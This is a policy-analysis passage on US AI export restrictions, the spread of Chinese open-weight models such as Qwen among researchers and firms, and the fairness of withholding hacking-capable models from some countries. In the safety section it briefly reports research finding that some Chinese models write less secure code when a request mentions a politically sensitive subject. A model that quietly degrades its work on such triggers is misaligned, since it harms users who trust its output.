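By August the government had selected 20 Indian models for support and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). This support came through the 2024 mission, so it isn't good evidence of a response to the events of June. The 237 projects share about 9.3 million chip-hours, an average of roughly 39,000 each, which is enough to run 55 chips for a month. That would help a university laboratory but would not produce a rival to Fable 5.

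None of these accounts mentions a government or company cancelling an American contract. People in the American technology industry predicted that foreign customers would hesitate, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, but Hoefer thought the order might be a one-off.

The most likely response, keeping a Chinese model as a backup, might not show up in sales figures. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses. An insurer in Munich might keep paying for Claude but also pay an engineer to make sure its software works with Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen. That would cost the insurer money, but Anthropic would not lose a sale until the next shutdown.

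### Does exclusion push people towards Chinese models?

Scientists' choices of language model give some evidence. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) used software to search 21 million articles and identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in their research. Papers that used only one family of models are the most informative, because comparing ten models doesn't show which one a researcher would choose.

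The share of these papers using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in the first half of 2026. Qwen's share reached 22.0 per cent, and the share using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0 per cent in 2025 to 8.6 per cent. Dunivin estimated how model choice differed between authors at Chinese institutions and authors with no apparent link to China, adjusting for date and field. The proprietary figures below are what remains after subtracting the two open-weight shares.

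| Authors, 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | Other open-weight models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Chinese institutions | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No apparent link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

The first row seems to support the idea that exclusion pushes people towards Chinese models, since American companies bar users in China. But nearly half of the papers from Chinese institutions still used proprietary models, which fits the large resale market there. Language, familiarity and local support probably matter too. Researchers who only wanted a model that no American company could withdraw could also have downloaded Llama, but those at Chinese institutions chose non-Chinese open-weight models slightly less often than other researchers did.

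Exclusion explains even less of the growth among authors with no apparent link to China. Their use of Chinese open-weight models rose from 0.3 per cent in 2023 to 9.2 per cent in 2026, though most of them could presumably have used GPT or Claude.

Dunivin acknowledges that the study can't separate the effects of price, performance, language and access. It also had authors' countries for only about 40 per cent of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen, so the true split could be different. Because the data stop in June 2026, they can't show any effect of the shutdown.

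American companies are a better test, because nobody excludes them from American models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that such companies use Chinese models for their cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

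The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they have a reason to stress how far the models have spread. Three companies are also too few to show how common the practice is. But the chairs' explanation fits other evidence. In July Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, switched many daily tasks to Kimi K3 because it seemed "snappier", according to AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). In August OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent, and Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise, according to Liu (2026) in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. Companies losing customers only because of national limits would have little reason to cut prices.

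The lack of American alternatives also matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo, published eleven days after the report, may rank higher. But the leading American developers don't release the weights of their best models to anyone, including Americans, so a company in any country that wants to run and alter a strong model on its own servers has a reason to choose a Chinese one. Withholding weights from everyone probably sends more customers to Chinese developers than withholding hosted access from particular countries.

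Researchers could measure the effect of the June order by comparing foreign customers with similar American ones. Suppose the share of Indian companies using Chinese models rose from 20 to 32 per cent over the following six months, while the American share rose from 20 to 28 per cent. Price and quality would probably explain most of the Indian increase, but the extra four points might reflect fear of another shutdown. The comparison would be imperfect, because American customers also lost Fable 5 and may have looked for a backup too.

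### What people get when they switch

A Chinese open-weight model solves part of the problem for someone who no longer trusts the US government, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. But its owner has no guarantee of getting the next version. The House chairs note that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Dunivin similarly writes that dependence in science is being "distributed rather than dissolved".

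The people left out may also end up with less safe models. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, warns that Chinese open models come with weaker safeguards, though its examples are early DeepSeek models. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. Companies can test for this, but small ones may not know they should.

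DoorDash's experience suggests that switching back from a Chinese model is usually easy. The company said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one built into a larger system might take six months. A hospital that adopted Qwen during an American shutdown could therefore return to an American model easily, unless it had rebuilt its records system around Qwen.

### Who is owed what

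Many people in poorer countries can't afford the best models, whatever the export rules say. The fairness dispute is about a further step, in which a developer or government decides that they may not have a model at all. The complaint runs like this:

1. Powerful hacking models make attacks more likely everywhere, because hospitals in Nairobi and New York run much of the same software.
2. People in excluded countries can't use those models to protect themselves.
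3. They had no say in whether anyone built the models.
4. So those who built them, or decided who may use them, owe the excluded people access or some other protection.

The danger to people without access to a model comes from theft, from rivals that catch up, and from the people who do have access, rather than from the model merely existing on its developer's secure servers. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. People in a targeted country could face attacks carried out with a model they are not allowed to use to defend themselves.

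Other attacks don't fit the complaint as well. The House chairs describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. South Korean defenders could use DeepSeek's models too. A country needs skilled staff and money for repairs to deal with that kind of attack, and access to a withheld model would not provide either.

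Some of the protection also reaches people who have no access, mostly through software that everyone uses. When Mozilla repairs Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview, a clinic in Kenya gets the same repair as a clinic in Ohio. But nobody on an American list of partners is likely to check the software behind a Kenyan mobile-money service or a hospital records system that only Kenyan hospitals use.

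The opposing argument is that nobody is owed early access to a dangerous tool. If a model can break into power grids, a developer is entitled to keep it from everyone, and giving it to forty careful organisations doesn't give others a right to it. Anthropic seems to have assumed something like this when it released Mythos Preview, since it chose its partners and offered no one else a way to claim a place. Each additional user also adds to the risk that someone malicious will get hold of an account, so equal access could leave poorer countries less safe.

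This is a good reply to someone who claims a right to the model, but a weaker one to someone who objects to how the places were shared out. No patient has a right to a place in a small medical trial, but patients can fairly object if the doctors choose by passport instead of by need. If Heron's developer has room for forty organisations, it should be able to explain why a large American bank got a place ahead of the company that runs most of East Africa's payments. The reply also gets weaker with time. It may justify a three-month wait, but after two years the emergency that justified the limit is long over and the excluded country is still without protection.

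Not all critics want a place on the list. *The Anthropic Suspension* (Singh, 2026), an article by an Indian major general, treats the shutdown as a reason for India to depend less on foreign AI and invest heavily in its own. That position is compatible with the view that nobody is owed access, because if the United States may withhold a model whenever it likes, a country that can afford to build one has a good reason to do so. Most countries can't afford to. Chatham House expects the G7's talk of a "trusted partners" scheme to increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

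Heron's developer would meet much of the complaint by sharing protection instead of the model. It could scan important software from excluded countries on its own servers, send the results to the software's maintainers and pay for some of the repairs, without giving anyone in those countries an account. There is a similar arrangement for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization, because companies abroad used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed that manufacturers using the shared samples should give something in return, such as a share of their vaccines in a pandemic.

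This would work less well for countries that the developer's government regards as enemies, since a list of flaws in their software is also a list of ways to attack them. Those countries would have little reason to hand over their code, or to believe that the developer had reported every flaw it found. It would also depend on goodwill. Indonesia could bargain because other countries needed its virus samples, and India has a market that American companies want. A small, poor country such as Malawi has much less to offer.
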